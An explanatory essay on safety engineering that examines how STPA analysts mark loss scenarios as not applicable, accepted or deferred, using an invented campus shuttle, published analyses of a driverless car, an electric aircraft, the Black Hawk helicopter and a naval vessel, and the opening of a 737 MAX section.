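# Setting aside loss scenarios in safety analysis as not applicable or acceptable

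## What it means to set a loss scenario aside

Safety analysis is the branch of engineering in which analysts work out how a system could cause a loss before it does. A loss is any outcome that stakeholders want to prevent, such as an injury, a wrecked vehicle, a failed mission or blocked emergency access. A loss scenario describes how such an outcome could come about, and even a modest system has many. Analysts respond to some scenarios by changing the design. They set others aside, either because they expect the system never to meet the conditions described or because the risk seems acceptable at the current stage of development.

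System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method that produces many such scenarios. It treats safety as a problem of control and not only of component failure. In their handbook for practitioners, Leveson and Thomas (2018) give an example from the car ferries of Washington State. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When the ferries moved, the devices disabled the parked rental cars, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. No component had failed and no one was hurt, but the stoppage was clearly still a loss. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) tries the method on the most capable AI models, and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies it to the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

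### The four steps of STPA

In an invented example, a university tries out an automated shuttle on a campus loop. The shuttle runs at up to 20 km/h, and a safety operator rides along to supervise the automation and brake if it makes a mistake.

In the first step, a team lists the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. The shuttle team lists two losses, injury to people and damage to property. It could have listed many more, since Leveson and Thomas allow any loss that any stakeholder finds unacceptable, and their own list includes a failed mission, unhappy customers and leaked information. They also tell analysts to document any loss they explicitly exclude, but the shuttle team makes no such note.

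A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under some worst-case conditions. For example, a chemical plant that releases toxic gas is in a hazardous state even when the wind carries the gas away from the town, because the engineers control the release but not the wind. The shuttle team settles on two hazards: the shuttle comes too close to a person or object, and the shuttle leaves its lane.

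The second step is to model the control structure, a diagram of the commands each controller gives and the information it gets back. On the shuttle, a dispatcher directs the safety operator, the operator can override the driving software, and the software commands the brakes and the steering. Each controller has a process model, which is its internal picture of what it controls, and problems often start when that picture is wrong. An arrow in the diagram means only that a command can be sent that way, and Leveson and Thomas warn against assuming that it will be obeyed.

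In the third step, the team checks every command for unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe in four ways, and all four apply to the shuttle's brake command. The software may fail to brake for a crossing cyclist. It may brake hard on an empty road while passengers are standing. It may brake for the cyclist too late. Or it may brake for the wrong length of time, for instance by holding the shuttle across the entrance to an ambulance bay for ten minutes. Each entry must state its context, because a command that was unsafe in every context would not have been included in the design.

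An existing safeguard does not justify leaving an entry off the list. Leveson and Thomas discuss an aircraft whose automatic brakes might not engage on landing, but whose pilots can brake manually with a separate system. The failure to brake stays on the list because, in the worst case, the manual system does not work or the pilots do not use it in time. For the same reason, the missed cyclist stays on the shuttle team's list whether or not there is an operator.

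The fourth step identifies the causes, and its results are the loss scenarios proper. Some explain why a controller would give an unsafe command, and others explain why a correct command would have no effect. In the aircraft example, the wheels slide on a wet runway instead of spinning, so the brake computer receives no sign of touchdown. It withholds the brakes because its process model still shows the aircraft in the air. In the shuttle example, the camera fails to detect the cyclist at dusk, so the software's model shows an empty road. In another shuttle scenario, the software does command the brakes, but the wheels slide on wet leaves.

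*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) describes a stricter form of this last step, in which the team writes broad scenarios first, looks for solutions to them straight away, and only then refines both. This order matters for the argument about dispositions because a team that closes a scenario as soon as it has written it never looks for solutions.

### Four dispositions and the record behind them

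A disposition is the recorded decision about a loss scenario. Mitigating a scenario means changing the design or operating rules to make the loss less likely or less severe; the risk that remains is the residual risk. Marking a scenario not applicable means claiming that it is irrelevant to the system as its makers intend it to run. For automated vehicles, this claim usually rests on the operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which the makers designed the system. Accepting a scenario means judging its risk tolerable, often for a limited period. Deferring a scenario means postponing that judgement, for example until a team designing a shuttle has chosen a wheelchair ramp and can say how the ramp might trap a foot. The team has not yet judged the risk tolerable, so someone still has to decide whether the shuttle may carry passengers in the meantime.

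A decision to set a loss scenario aside rests on assumptions about the system, its users or its surroundings, and it holds only while those assumptions stay true. Leveson and Thomas give the example of TCAS, the airborne system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them how to avoid it. TCAS gives no avoidance instruction if a pilot switches it on in the middle of a conflict. This limitation appears in the specification Leveson wrote for the system, and she and Thomas count limitations of this kind as accepted risks. Accepting this one assumes that pilots turn TCAS on before take-off except in unusual circumstances, and an airline can check in an audit whether they do.

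For the invented shuttle, a record of four scenarios might look like this.

| | Snow | Cyclist | Ambulance bay | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Snow hides the lane markings; the software steers out of the lane | The camera misses a cyclist at dusk; the software does not brake | A sensor fault triggers a stop; the shuttle stands across the bay | Roadworks move the kerb; the software follows the old map |
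| Disposition | Not applicable: outside the ODD | Accept during the trial | Accept | Mitigate: compare map and road every morning |
| Assumption | The shuttle does not run in snow | The operator sees the cyclist and brakes in time | A standing shuttle injures no one | Roads do not change between the check and the last run |
| Evidence | ODD statement: "lane markings visible" | Operator training; braking tests at midday | Trial log: 31 unplanned stops, no injuries | Test runs on a deliberately altered route |
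| Owner | Operations manager | Trial safety lead | Trial safety lead | Mapping engineer |
| Expires | Start of the winter timetable | First run without an operator | End of the trial | Opening of a new route |
| Reopens | Any run on covered markings | Any late or missed intervention | An injury during a stop | Any mismatch between map and sensors |

The map entry is a good example of a sound entry. The team found a cheap measure, tested it, and clearly recorded the residual risk, which is roadworks that begin at noon.

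The cyclist entry relies entirely on the operator. At 20 km/h the shuttle covers 5.6 metres a second, so if the operator takes a second and a half to notice that the software has not braked and press the button, the shuttle travels more than eight metres before the brakes engage. The evidence also doesn't match the scenario, because the braking tests took place at midday and the cyclist comes at dusk. Accepting the scenario may well still be reasonable for a low-speed trial with an attentive operator, but the assumption that the operator will intervene needs its own evidence and no longer holds once the shuttle runs without an operator on board.

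In the ambulance entry, "injures no one" describes the 31 stops in the log, but a hazard must be judged by its worst case. While the shuttle is stopped in front of an ambulance bay, an ambulance could arrive with a patient whose heart has stopped. The scenario can therefore lead to injury or death, which counts as a loss even on the team's own short list. An earlier warning was that the ten-minute standstill matched none of the team's hazards, because the shuttle was neither too close to anything nor out of its lane. Leveson and Thomas treat an unsafe control action without a hazard as a sign that a hazard may be missing, and advise analysts to go back and revise the list. The shuttle team instead closed the entry and chose a similarly narrow reopening event. A delayed ambulance would not reopen the entry unless someone traced the patient's injury back to the stop.

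A table like this covers only scenarios that somebody wrote down and decided on. After an accident, two other cases can look much the same to an outsider. The team might have bought a lane-keeping system that depends on painted lines, a design decision that ruled out snow without anyone discussing it. Or nobody might have thought of snow. The definition of the domain can cause that oversight. *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (2020) describes a procedure in which experts derive hazardous scenarios from the vehicle's ODD and its possible malfunctions. Experts who start from an ODD of dry roads have little reason to bring up snow, and if they don't, the table will have no entry for anyone to dispute.

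### Three meanings of "outside the domain"

The snow entry depends on a phrase that people use for three different situations. A formal definition helps to separate them. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, starts from the operational domain, which covers all the surroundings in which vehicles move: terrain, roads, weather and traffic. The ODD of a particular vehicle is a subset of it. A specification made of simple statements marks out the subset, and for the shuttle it could read:

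Spec = (road = campus loop) ∧ (lane markings = visible) ∧ (speed ≤ 20 km/h)

The sign ∧ means "and", so a set of conditions belongs to the ODD exactly when every statement in the specification is true of it. Snow on the markings makes the second statement false, which makes the whole specification false and puts the shuttle outside its ODD. This doesn't determine whether the shuttle will ever encounter snow on the markings, and there are three possible answers to that question.

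A scenario may be not applicable because its condition cannot occur. On a campus without railway tracks, for example, a scenario in which a shuttle stalls in front of a train is not applicable. Such claims can become outdated. Leveson and Thomas report on a chemical company that had judged a catalyst inert in the 1970s and put its possible contribution to an accident at zero. Over the years, the catalyst's composition and manufacture changed. Two of the company's plants had explosions related to the catalyst, but the designers of a new plant still assumed it was inert. That plant later had a serious accident.

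A second possibility is that the condition occurs but an enforced restriction keeps the system away from it. For example, the dispatcher cancels the service when the forecast mentions snow, and the shuttle will not start without the dispatcher's release. A real example is TCAS, which offers no protection against an aircraft without a working transponder, the radio device that reports an aircraft's position data. Its designers assumed that all aircraft would have one. Leveson and Thomas point out that a country's airspace rules may enforce this, and that somebody has to make sure they do. The scenario is "not applicable" only while the restriction is enforced. Enforcement can fail like any other safeguard, so the analysis should include scenarios for its failure.

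Alternatively, the makers may not have designed the system for the condition, and nothing prevents the system from encountering it. This is the case in the shuttle record, where the only evidence is the ODD statement, which documents what the engineers had in mind. Suppose the shuttle leaves its stop on a dry road at 3:00 pm and snow begins to settle at 3:20. The shuttle is then outside its ODD, moving at 20 km/h with passengers on board. Writing "not applicable" did not make the software any better at finding a hidden lane. The loss remains possible, but the team has taken the scenario off its list of things to work on.

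A vehicle could enforce its own boundary through ODD monitoring, which Shakeri defines as a continuous check of whether the conditions that the sensors measure satisfy the specification. The check works only for conditions that the sensors can measure, and a vehicle may lack a detector for one that matters (Shakeri's example is smoke). It also depends on what the specification mentions. Under what Shakeri calls the permissive assumption, a specification that does not mention an attribute permits every value of it. If the shuttle's ODD named only the route and the speed, snow would be inside the domain, and the team could not call the scenario inapplicable.

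If the monitor detects the snow, the shuttle needs to reach a minimal risk condition, the stable state, usually a stop, that an automated vehicle tries to reach when it cannot continue its trip. According to *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026), this can mean pulling over safely or, in severe cases, stopping in the path of travel. On this campus, that path runs past the ambulance bay. A team that sets the snow scenario aside because "the shuttle will just stop" is relying on its verdict about stops, which is the weakest entry in the record.

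### The case for dispositions, and two objections

A team still need not work on every scenario. Suppose the shuttle has ten commands, each of the four types of unsafe control action yields one entry per command, and each entry gets one scenario in each of the four classes that Thomas distinguishes. That makes 160 scenarios before any are refined. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), on electric aircraft that take off vertically, added a method of prioritising to the standard steps because of the complexity and volume of the results. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* instead considers reducing the workload with language models that could take over part of the analysis from human experts. Teams commonly rank scenarios by risk and leave the lowest-ranked ones alone.

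No vehicle now in question works everywhere. On the scale set by the engineering body SAE, a level 4 vehicle drives itself without human help only inside its operational design domain (ODD), and only level 5, which is still notional, has no such boundary. An enforced boundary is itself a safeguard, and often the best one available, because a shuttle kept in its depot cannot drift out of its lane. Developers following the University of York's guidance on safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, therefore define and validate a model of the operating domain in the first stage. A written decision to set a scenario aside also has a clear advantage over silence, because an outsider can read it and object.

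Two objections remain, and both concern what happens to a scenario after it gets its label.

A set-aside scenario receives no design work, even though an inexpensive safeguard may exist. People tend to notice safeguards once they work through a concrete scenario. Thomas shows this with the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe. Its legs vibrated as they unfolded, the sensors registered a touchdown, and the software shut off the descent engines while the craft was still in the air. The crash happened partly because no requirement prevented the software from shutting off the engines without an active landing indication. Thomas remarks that such solutions look obvious to anyone who has the scenario in front of them, but much less so to someone with a thousand pages of design information. The lander is evidence only about how people find safeguards, because the safety assessment had overlooked the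 problem and nobody had set it aside on record. Better evidence about set-aside scenarios would come from cases in which someone considered a scenario and dismissed it although an affordable remedy was available at the time.

In Leveson and Thomas's experience, projects often dismiss hazards with perfectly reasonable causal scenarios as marginal or extremely unlikely early in development, when nobody can know the likelihood. A remedy also costs least at that stage. They cite a 1984 estimate by Frola and Miller that 70 to 90 per cent of safety-related design decisions are made in the concept stage, after which changes may be infeasible or enormously expensive. If so, a scenario judged "acceptable for now" can end up being accepted permanently. A fair reply is that safeguards bring risks of their own. The designers of TCAS let pilots suppress its avoidance instructions during take-off and landing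 to spare them a distraction, which created a new scenario in which a pilot leaves the instructions switched off. A rule that the shuttle must roll clear of the ambulance bay before it stops would be easy to write, but it would keep a shuttle with a faulty sensor moving for another ten metres.

The other objection is that a filter based on injury drops every other kind of loss. Some of this filtering comes from the vocabulary. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) compares the terms of STPA with those of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. STPA begins from losses in general, while the standard is concerned with the health of persons. Analysts can also narrow STPA itself. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), a German study of conditions that trigger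 hazardous behaviour in vehicles without any fault, works with one hazard that has a clear link to death or injury. It treats losses with no close link to human harm, such as lower customer satisfaction or environmental damage, as questionable for its purpose. That limit is defensible for one study, and the paper states it, but it becomes a problem when a developer applies it to a decision about what to build.

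Even an analysis of ordinary driving software can count traffic congestion as an accident. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018) examined a system that keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car in front. It lists congestion in the same accident entry as a collision with the vehicle behind, and its hazards include a full stop when there is no vehicle ahead. With a similar entry, the shuttle team could have linked the ten-minute stop across the ambulance bay to a hazard, and a log of 31 stops without injury would not have been enough to set the scenario aside.

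## Published analyses that filter their scenarios

The shuttle team is invented, and engineers who analyse real systems work with much longer lists. Four published analyses, of a driverless car, an electric aircraft, a military helicopter and a naval vessel, give enough detail to show what happened to the items that nobody pursued. Their filters differ greatly, as does the chance that a later reader could find a removed item and reopen it.

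### Scenarios left to another analysis

A team at the Technical University of Braunschweig wrote *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, the German study mentioned earlier for its choice of a single hazard. The team was looking for triggering conditions, such as a low sun. These come under ISO 21448, the standard on "safety of the intended functionality", while faults and failures in hardware and software come under ISO 26262.

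The team analysed the hazard of a level 4 vehicle coming too close to a pedestrian, either because it does not stop for someone in its lane or because it leaves its lane towards someone nearby. From these two cases the team derived 14 unsafe control actions. It left out two that were mistakes by a remote human driver because it thought such mistakes need a separate analysis. For the other 12, it wrote 103 loss scenarios. In one scenario, the vehicle estimates its own motion incorrectly, so the controller gives no brake command and the vehicle hits the pedestrian.

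The team then cut the 103 scenarios to 55. The 48 it removed mainly involved broken control units or communication networks, which fall under ISO 26262. Such failures can still kill a pedestrian, but the team held that a different analysis should deal with them. This is a deferral in the sense used above, and it works only if someone takes over the deferred scenarios. The team discarded them as it went along and left the task of connecting such failures to an ISO 26262 analysis for future work. The article gives the number of scenarios removed and the reason, but describes no handover. That does no harm in an academic trial of a method. In a company with one department for each standard, however, each department could easily assume that the other was handling a scenario.

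The team linked the remaining 55 scenarios to 18 triggering conditions, also a coarse selection. ISO 21448 suggests distinguishing rain, sleet, lying snow, falling snow, hail and fog, among other things. The team instead used rainfall, a wet road, a dirty road and a dirty vehicle, and explained in a footnote that this was enough to test the approach. That is fair, but a developer preparing for winter on public roads would need the longer list.

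The Braunschweig team was more worried about scenarios that are lost earlier in the analysis, without any record. If the analysts forget a dangerous movement, they never write down the commands that could cause it or the scenarios that would have followed. For example, a stationary vehicle that sets off while someone is crossing in front of it fits neither of the two movements very well, so nobody would have considered that scenario.

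### Ranking without deleting

*A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (El Badaoui, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a project with the UK Civil Aviation Authority on electric aircraft that take off vertically. The analysis covered everyone from the regulator down to the pilot and produced 318 unsafe control actions (317 in one passage). The project ranked 110 of them as high priority but deleted none, and the other 208 remain in a coloured matrix.

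An item's place in the matrix depends on two scores. The analysts supply one by multiplying a severity score by a factor for the controller that gives the command. To set the severity scores, they divided each of five losses (people, property, mission, customer confidence and business goals) into four degrees, and stakeholders ranked the resulting 20 outcomes in a series of workshops. The death of everyone involved scores 20, complete loss of the aircraft 17 and complete loss of customer confidence 16. Minor injuries score 10, below a serious loss of customer confidence at 12. The controller factor ranges from 6 for the regulator to 1 for the pilot, because decisions at the top affect more people.

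An aerodrome that keeps an aircraft with a nearly empty battery waiting in the air scores 20 × 3 = 60. A pilot who requests a landing too late, while descending towards a busy aerodrome in poor visibility, scores 20 × 1 = 20. A regulator who issues a certificate too late for a scheduled flight endangers no one but scores 12 × 6 = 72. The late certificate therefore scores more than three times as much as the late landing request, which could kill everyone on board. The multiplication treats ranks as amounts, although nobody in the workshops had said that an outcome with 20 points was twice as bad as one with 10. El Badaoui and colleagues concede that using one factor per controller may misstate the influence of a particular command.

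The other score comes from aviation experts. They rate each item from 1 to 3 for the disruption it causes, how critical it is, how hard it is to detect and how many other parties it affects. They add a 1 if existing regulations leave the item open and it is likely to occur, and a 0 if regulations already deal with it. The analysts rescale each criterion to run from 0 to 1, using the lowest and highest ratings that any item received:

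f_norm = (f − min f) / (max f − min f)

They then add up the five results. In the worked example, an item rated 3, 3, 2, 3 and 0 gets a total of 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 1 + 0 = 3.5.

Because experts can be wrong, the project added a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the scoring 1,000 times with random changes to the ratings. Each run changes every rating by a random amount of up to 10 per cent in either direction, adds up the scores and ranks the items. An item's final expert score is its average rank plus the standard deviation of its ranks, and a confidence interval helps to separate ties.

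The simulation tests less than it appears to, because a 10 per cent change turns a rating of 2 into something between 1.8 and 2.2, whereas an expert who disagreed would choose 1 or 3. El Badaoui and colleagues themselves compare two experts who put a pair of items in opposite orders. The confidence interval shows only how precisely the simulation has estimated its average, so it shrinks with more runs however much the experts disagree. Adding the standard deviation also moves an item with an unstable rank down the list, because rank 1 is the most urgent, but a cautious team would want a doubtful item to move up.

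The two scores partly correct each other. The experts considered the late landing request far more urgent than the late certificate. But of the ten items that the paper works through in full, six could kill everyone on board and only four were rated high priority, so at least two potentially fatal items were not.

The timing of the ranking matters more than the arithmetic. The project ranks its items before the fourth step of STPA, in which analysts write the loss scenarios. The experts therefore have to judge each unsafe command without a worked-out account of its possible causes or how easily someone could prevent it. The 208 lower-ranked items stay on record for a later team to take up, which is a clear advantage over deleting them. But until then they don't go through the fourth step, where people usually notice safeguards, and El Badaoui and colleagues mention that the timetable for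 introducing these aircraft is tight.

### How "improbable" closes a scenario

Most engineers who rank risks use a matrix of severity and likelihood. *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (Leveson, 2019) reproduces the version from MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's system safety standard.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
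| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth row, "eliminated", holds hazards that no longer exist. The risk level also determines who may accept the risk. If analysts change a catastrophe's likelihood from occasional to improbable, its risk drops from high to medium, the same level as a negligible mishap that happens frequently. The scenario is still in the file, but a programme with limited money will work on the high and serious entries first.

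Much therefore depends on the word "improbable", and Leveson, who created STPA, argues that analysts seldom have grounds for using it. Past failure rates are a poor guide to a new design with new software, and even an unchanged design is used in new ways and new surroundings. She also draws on research by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on how people judge risk. People tend to stop searching once they have found one cause, and to judge an event unlikely when they struggle to imagine a cause, so an analyst may write "improbable" only because no cause came to mind.

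Leveson's main example is the UH-60M Upgrade, a version of the Black Hawk helicopter in which computers pass the pilots' inputs to the rotors. The official safety assessment rated "loss of displayed flight state information" as catastrophic but improbable. It considered only two safeguards, redundant hardware and rigorous software development. Redundancy helps when a part wears out, but software does not wear out, and two computers running the same flawed program make the same mistake. Rigorous development helps programmers meet the requirements, but according to Leveson almost all software-related accidents come from flawed requirements, often because they omit a case.

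The assessment also gave low likelihoods to the loss of attitude information, heading, aircraft health data and communications. It treated each loss separately, and analysts who work this way usually assume that failures are independent. If two displays each fail on one flight in 10,000 and the failures are independent, both fail together on one flight in 100 million. But if every failure comes from a flaw in their shared software, the crew loses both displays at once on one flight in 10,000, possibly in dust or fog, when they need them most.

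Leveson points out that some of these supposedly unlikely losses had already played a part in Black Hawk accidents. In 1994, American F-15 pilots shot down two Black Hawks over Iraq after communication broke down between the helicopter crews, the fighter pilots and the controllers in a surveillance aircraft. The STPA included this combination. The official matrix for the upgrade left it out, and although one accident does not refute a low likelihood, it had given the analysts a real case to work from.

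The matrix also has mathematical faults. Leveson cites Anthony Cox's 2008 article "What's Wrong with Risk Matrices", which found that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when the frequent events are mild and the severe ones rare. An invented example is a two-by-two matrix divided at a likelihood of 50 per cent and a loss of 50 million dollars. A scenario with a 65 per cent chance of losing 10 million falls in a middle cell, and one with a 40 per cent chance of losing 35 million falls in the lowest. The expected losses are 6.5 million and 14 million, so the matrix ranks the smaller risk higher.

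### What STPA found on the same helicopter

These claims are based on the STPA in *A New Approach to Hazard Analysis for Rotorcraft* (2016), by Abrecht, Arterburn and colleagues, including Leveson. The team found 126 unsafe control actions in the electrical and flight control systems and wrote causal scenarios for each.

The helicopter analysis also filters its scenarios. The helicopter has more than 200 warnings, cautions and advisories, but for lack of resources the analysis covers only those connected with these two systems. It includes a diagram of the army's command structure but analyses only the aircraft. Its definition of an accident includes a failed mission, yet it lists only two losses, damage to the aircraft and harm to people. All of this is in the paper, so a reader knows where the analysis stops.

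One of their scenarios begins when both main generators have failed and the helicopter is flying on its batteries. The crew has to switch off equipment to make the power last until landing, but cannot tell quickly enough what is safe to switch off. The army already knew about this emergency. In its manuals, it told crews to land as soon as possible and disconnect unnecessary equipment, but did not name the equipment or say how much power each item used. The official analysts had not set the scenario aside. They considered it covered by this procedure, which was too vague to use in a hurry. Abrecht and colleagues later worked through the scenario and proposed, among other things, that the manual should list mission equipment by power consumption, which is a very cheap safeguard.

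A list of failures can miss a cause of ice on the rotor blades. The official assessment included a breakdown of the auxiliary power unit, which supplies the blades' de-icing system when a generator fails. The STPA also included the crew not switching on a working unit, which lets the blades ice up too but involves no broken part.

Abrecht and colleagues also found a weakness in the official assessment that readers can check without trusting STPA. The official analysts rated the loss of steering cues as critical and expected the crew to fly by looking outside instead. That safeguard depended on the crew noticing the loss, but the analysts had listed a crew that does not notice it among the causes of danger.

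This is good evidence that the official assessment overlooked causes, but weaker evidence that those causes were likely. Leveson writes that STPA found realistic and relatively likely scenarios behind every failure that the official analysts had dismissed as improbable. But she also argues that people are terrible at estimating likelihood, and "relatively likely" is her own estimate, in favor of a competing method she developed. She calls her evidence on the accuracy of risk matrices anecdotal. The comparison doesn't include a count of how often the failures dismissed as improbable later occurred.

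### Strength of controls instead of likelihood

If nobody can estimate likelihood, a team still needs some way to decide what to work on. Leveson suggests replacing likelihood with the strength of the controls that designers could apply to each cause. Her example scale has four ranks:

1. Design can eliminate the cause, with high assurance.
2. Design can make the cause rarer or keep it under control.
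3. Design or operating procedures can detect the cause when it occurs and limit its effects.
4. Only training and procedures are available.

Leveson describes a scenario in which a Black Hawk crew does not press the pedals far enough. The main rotor's torque tends to turn the fuselage, and the pilots use the pedals to counter it. If they press too little, they lose control and may hit the ground or an obstacle. Leveson gives five possible reasons why the crew does not realise that anything is wrong. She names controls for them but does not rank these controls, though her scale suggests roughly the following ranks.

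| Why the crew does not realise | Possible control | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| The instruments malfunction in poor visibility | Redundancy and fault-tolerant design | 2 |
| The instruments work but show too little | Better interface, checked by a human factors expert | 2 |
| The crew misunderstands how the flight control system carries out its inputs | Better interface, plus training | 2, backed up by 4 |
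| The crew is confused about which mode the automation is in | System design and better feedback | 2 or 3 |
| The feedback from the controls is wrong or insufficient | System design and better feedback | 2 or 3 |

Only the top row is about broken instruments, the kind of event that a failure rate describes. The events in the other four rows can happen on a helicopter in perfect working order, so a low failure rate would not measure how likely they are. The table also gives the designers their next steps, whereas a rating of "improbable" would give them no reason to do anything further.

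The scale does not account for how often a cause arises, so a situation that crews meet every week and one they meet once in a career both get rank 4 if training is the only way to address them. Leveson admits that she assumes stronger controls make the hazard less likely, but she considers this a better assumption than projecting old failure rates into the future or inventing probabilities for software and people. She reports no test of how accurate her ranks are, so they have no advantage over the matrix on that point.

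A team can also misuse a "potential" rank. Early in a project, a cause that designers *could* eliminate gets rank 1, meaning low likelihood. If the team then treats the scenario as a small risk and spends its money elsewhere, the easiest problem to fix stays in the design. Leveson does say that the risk rises if designers leave the controls out, so the team has to replace the potential rank with one based on the controls it has actually built.

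Two of her students, Gregorian and Yoo (2021), turned the idea into a full matrix in *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis*. They use the effectiveness of mitigation in place of probability and apply the matrix to a future military helicopter. Their scale is reversed, with higher numbers for better controls. In slides on the same work, Yoo and Gregorian (2021) give a 1 to a cause that only training and procedures can address, and a 0 to a cause if no mitigation exists or if nobody ever applies it.

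Yoo and Gregorian also order the work differently from the electric aircraft project. They have the team complete the STPA, judge how bad each scenario would be without safeguards and think of mitigations. The team then scores the mitigations and plots the scenario on the matrix, so it has at least looked for a remedy before giving a scenario a low position. This takes longer, because the team has to work through every scenario before it knows which ones are urgent.

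### A naval vessel and a collision

Leveson's most dramatic example is a new naval vessel with a software-intensive positioning system. She writes that the navy put the vessel into operation based on the official risk assessment and ignored the STPA. Within two months, the vessel collided with a nuclear submarine, causing extensive damage. If her account is right, the case strongly supports the argument about dispositions.

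In the master's thesis *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis Applied to an Offshore Supply Vessel Dynamic Positioning*, Abrecht (2016) used STPA to study navy supply vessels that escort another vessel. In dynamic positioning, a computer controls the thrusters, rudders and engines to hold a ship's position automatically. Operators often use it next to a drilling platform that hardly moves, but on escort duty the computer has to follow a fast-moving target. A collision with that target is one of the accidents Abrecht set out to prevent.

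The official analysts had considered collisions too. They had drawn fault trees, diagrams that trace an unwanted event back to its causes, for collisions in both automatic and manual operation. They had also carried out a failure modes and effects analysis, in which analysts take each component in turn and ask what happens if it fails. This method itself filters out scenarios. Under NASA guidance that Abrecht quotes, analysts assume that only one failure has occurred and stop as soon as they reach a redundant part, which they count as working. They therefore set aside a scenario once they reach a backup, even if the backup would react to the same bad data in the same way.

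Abrecht reports that his STPA found every component failure in the official analyses, and many other problems that they had missed or inadequately mitigated. People outside Leveson's group have made the underlying criticism too. *A systems approach to risk analysis of maritime operations*, a Norwegian study, describes risk assessment for dynamic positioning as focused on technical reliability and redundancy, and argues that analysts should also consider errors in software requirements, late or unsafe human decisions and poor coordination. A speaker from the Norwegian Shipowners' Association made much the same complaint at an industry conference in 2004. Together, these sources give decent support to the claim that the usual analyses of these systems leave out important causes.

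There is much less evidence for the claim about the submarine. Leveson writes only that the accident scenario "sounds like" one that the STPA had identified. She does not name the vessel, quote the scenario or cite an investigation, so a reader cannot compare the two. Her students have analysed other collisions, but these were between supply vessels. Mackovjak's *Systems theoretic accident analysis of an offshore supply vessel collision* examines one from July 2014, and Abrecht's thesis examines a fictionalised one. Both confirm the undisputed point that ships with dynamic positioning can collide, but neither provides evidence about the submarine.

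Even on her account, the navy set the submarine scenario aside only through a programme decision to disregard the whole analysis, which left every scenario in it unaddressed. Nobody marked the scenario "not applicable" or "acceptable", or recorded any other judgement on it. Disregarding the analysis would still be a serious failure, but a stricter rule for filling in dispositions would not have prevented it, because the decision-makers were not using the document that contained them.

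### Long lists and limited time

Engineers filter scenarios because there can be so many. The shuttle had 160, and real systems can produce many more. Abrecht and colleagues describe three scenarios for one of their 126 unsafe control actions and five for another. If the rest are similar, two subsystems of one helicopter would produce about 380 to 630 scenarios. If six experts each needed two hours for every one of the 318 items in the electric aircraft project, the full list would take about 3,800 person-hours and the top 110 items about 1,300. A team that treated every item as equally urgent would probably spend its first months on whichever items were listed first.

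In *Discussion of Some FAQ Submitted by Workshop Attendees*, Leveson accepts that teams have to rank their findings, but writes that the risk matrix misses catastrophic scenarios. She proposes ranking by something other than likelihood, perhaps by how well people can mitigate or control a hazard.

Unlike deletion, ranking keeps every scenario on the list and only sets the order in which a team addresses them. The electric aircraft project ranked and kept its whole list. The Braunschweig team removed 48 scenarios from its own analysis on the grounds that they belonged in another one. The official Black Hawk analysts kept their entries on record, but with a rating that gave people little reason to look at them again. This was formally a ranking, but a ranking has the same effect as deletion if the project runs out of time or money before anyone reaches the lower entries, and a project can rarely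 guarantee that it won't.

Analysts can also shorten the work without dropping anything. The Braunschweig team found that a single triggering condition could be connected with more than 40 of its 55 scenarios. Engineers who make the sensors cope with a low sun therefore improve many scenarios at once, without having to rank them. Abrecht and colleagues note that engineers can often write a design requirement directly from an unsafe control action, so they can leave the detailed scenarios for the harder cases. Leveson recommends starting from hazards, so that analysts look only at the component failures that could lead to one, but this approach depends on how complete the list of hazards is.

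An item can also be dropped from a ranking because it has become a fixed requirement and no longer needs to be compared. Leveson describes a NASA project that compared hundreds of possible designs for crewed space missions. The project originally scored damage to the environment of Earth and other planets. The managers then decided that every mission had to comply with NASA's planetary protection standards, and removed the environment from the comparison. Environmental damage was still unacceptable, and designs could no longer trade protection against cost or weight.

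The same project scored each mitigation's cost and difficulty as well as its effectiveness. Most rankings leave out cost, which puts cheap safeguards at a disadvantage. The remedy for the battery scenario, a list of equipment by power consumption, takes up perhaps a page in a helicopter manual. If that scenario ranked 300th out of 500, a team working from the top down might never get to it. If the team also sorted its list by the cost of the remedy, it could have the page written within a week.

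## The Boeing 737 MAX and the assumed pilot response

The official Black Hawk analysts expected a crew that lost its steering cues to notice and look outside. Boeing relied on pilots in a similar way when it assessed flight-control software for the 737 MAX airliner. Its engineers considered what would happen if the software pushed the nose down by mistake, tested this in a simulator, rated its severity and accepted it because they assumed pilots would quickly correct it. The aircraft entered passenger service in May 2017. By March 2019, two had crashed after the software pushed the nose down by mistake, killing all 346 people on board.

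### What the software did

Boeing developed the 737 MAX from an older 737 and mounted its larger engines higher and further forward. In some manoeuvres, the new engines tended to push the nose up. Boeing countered this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

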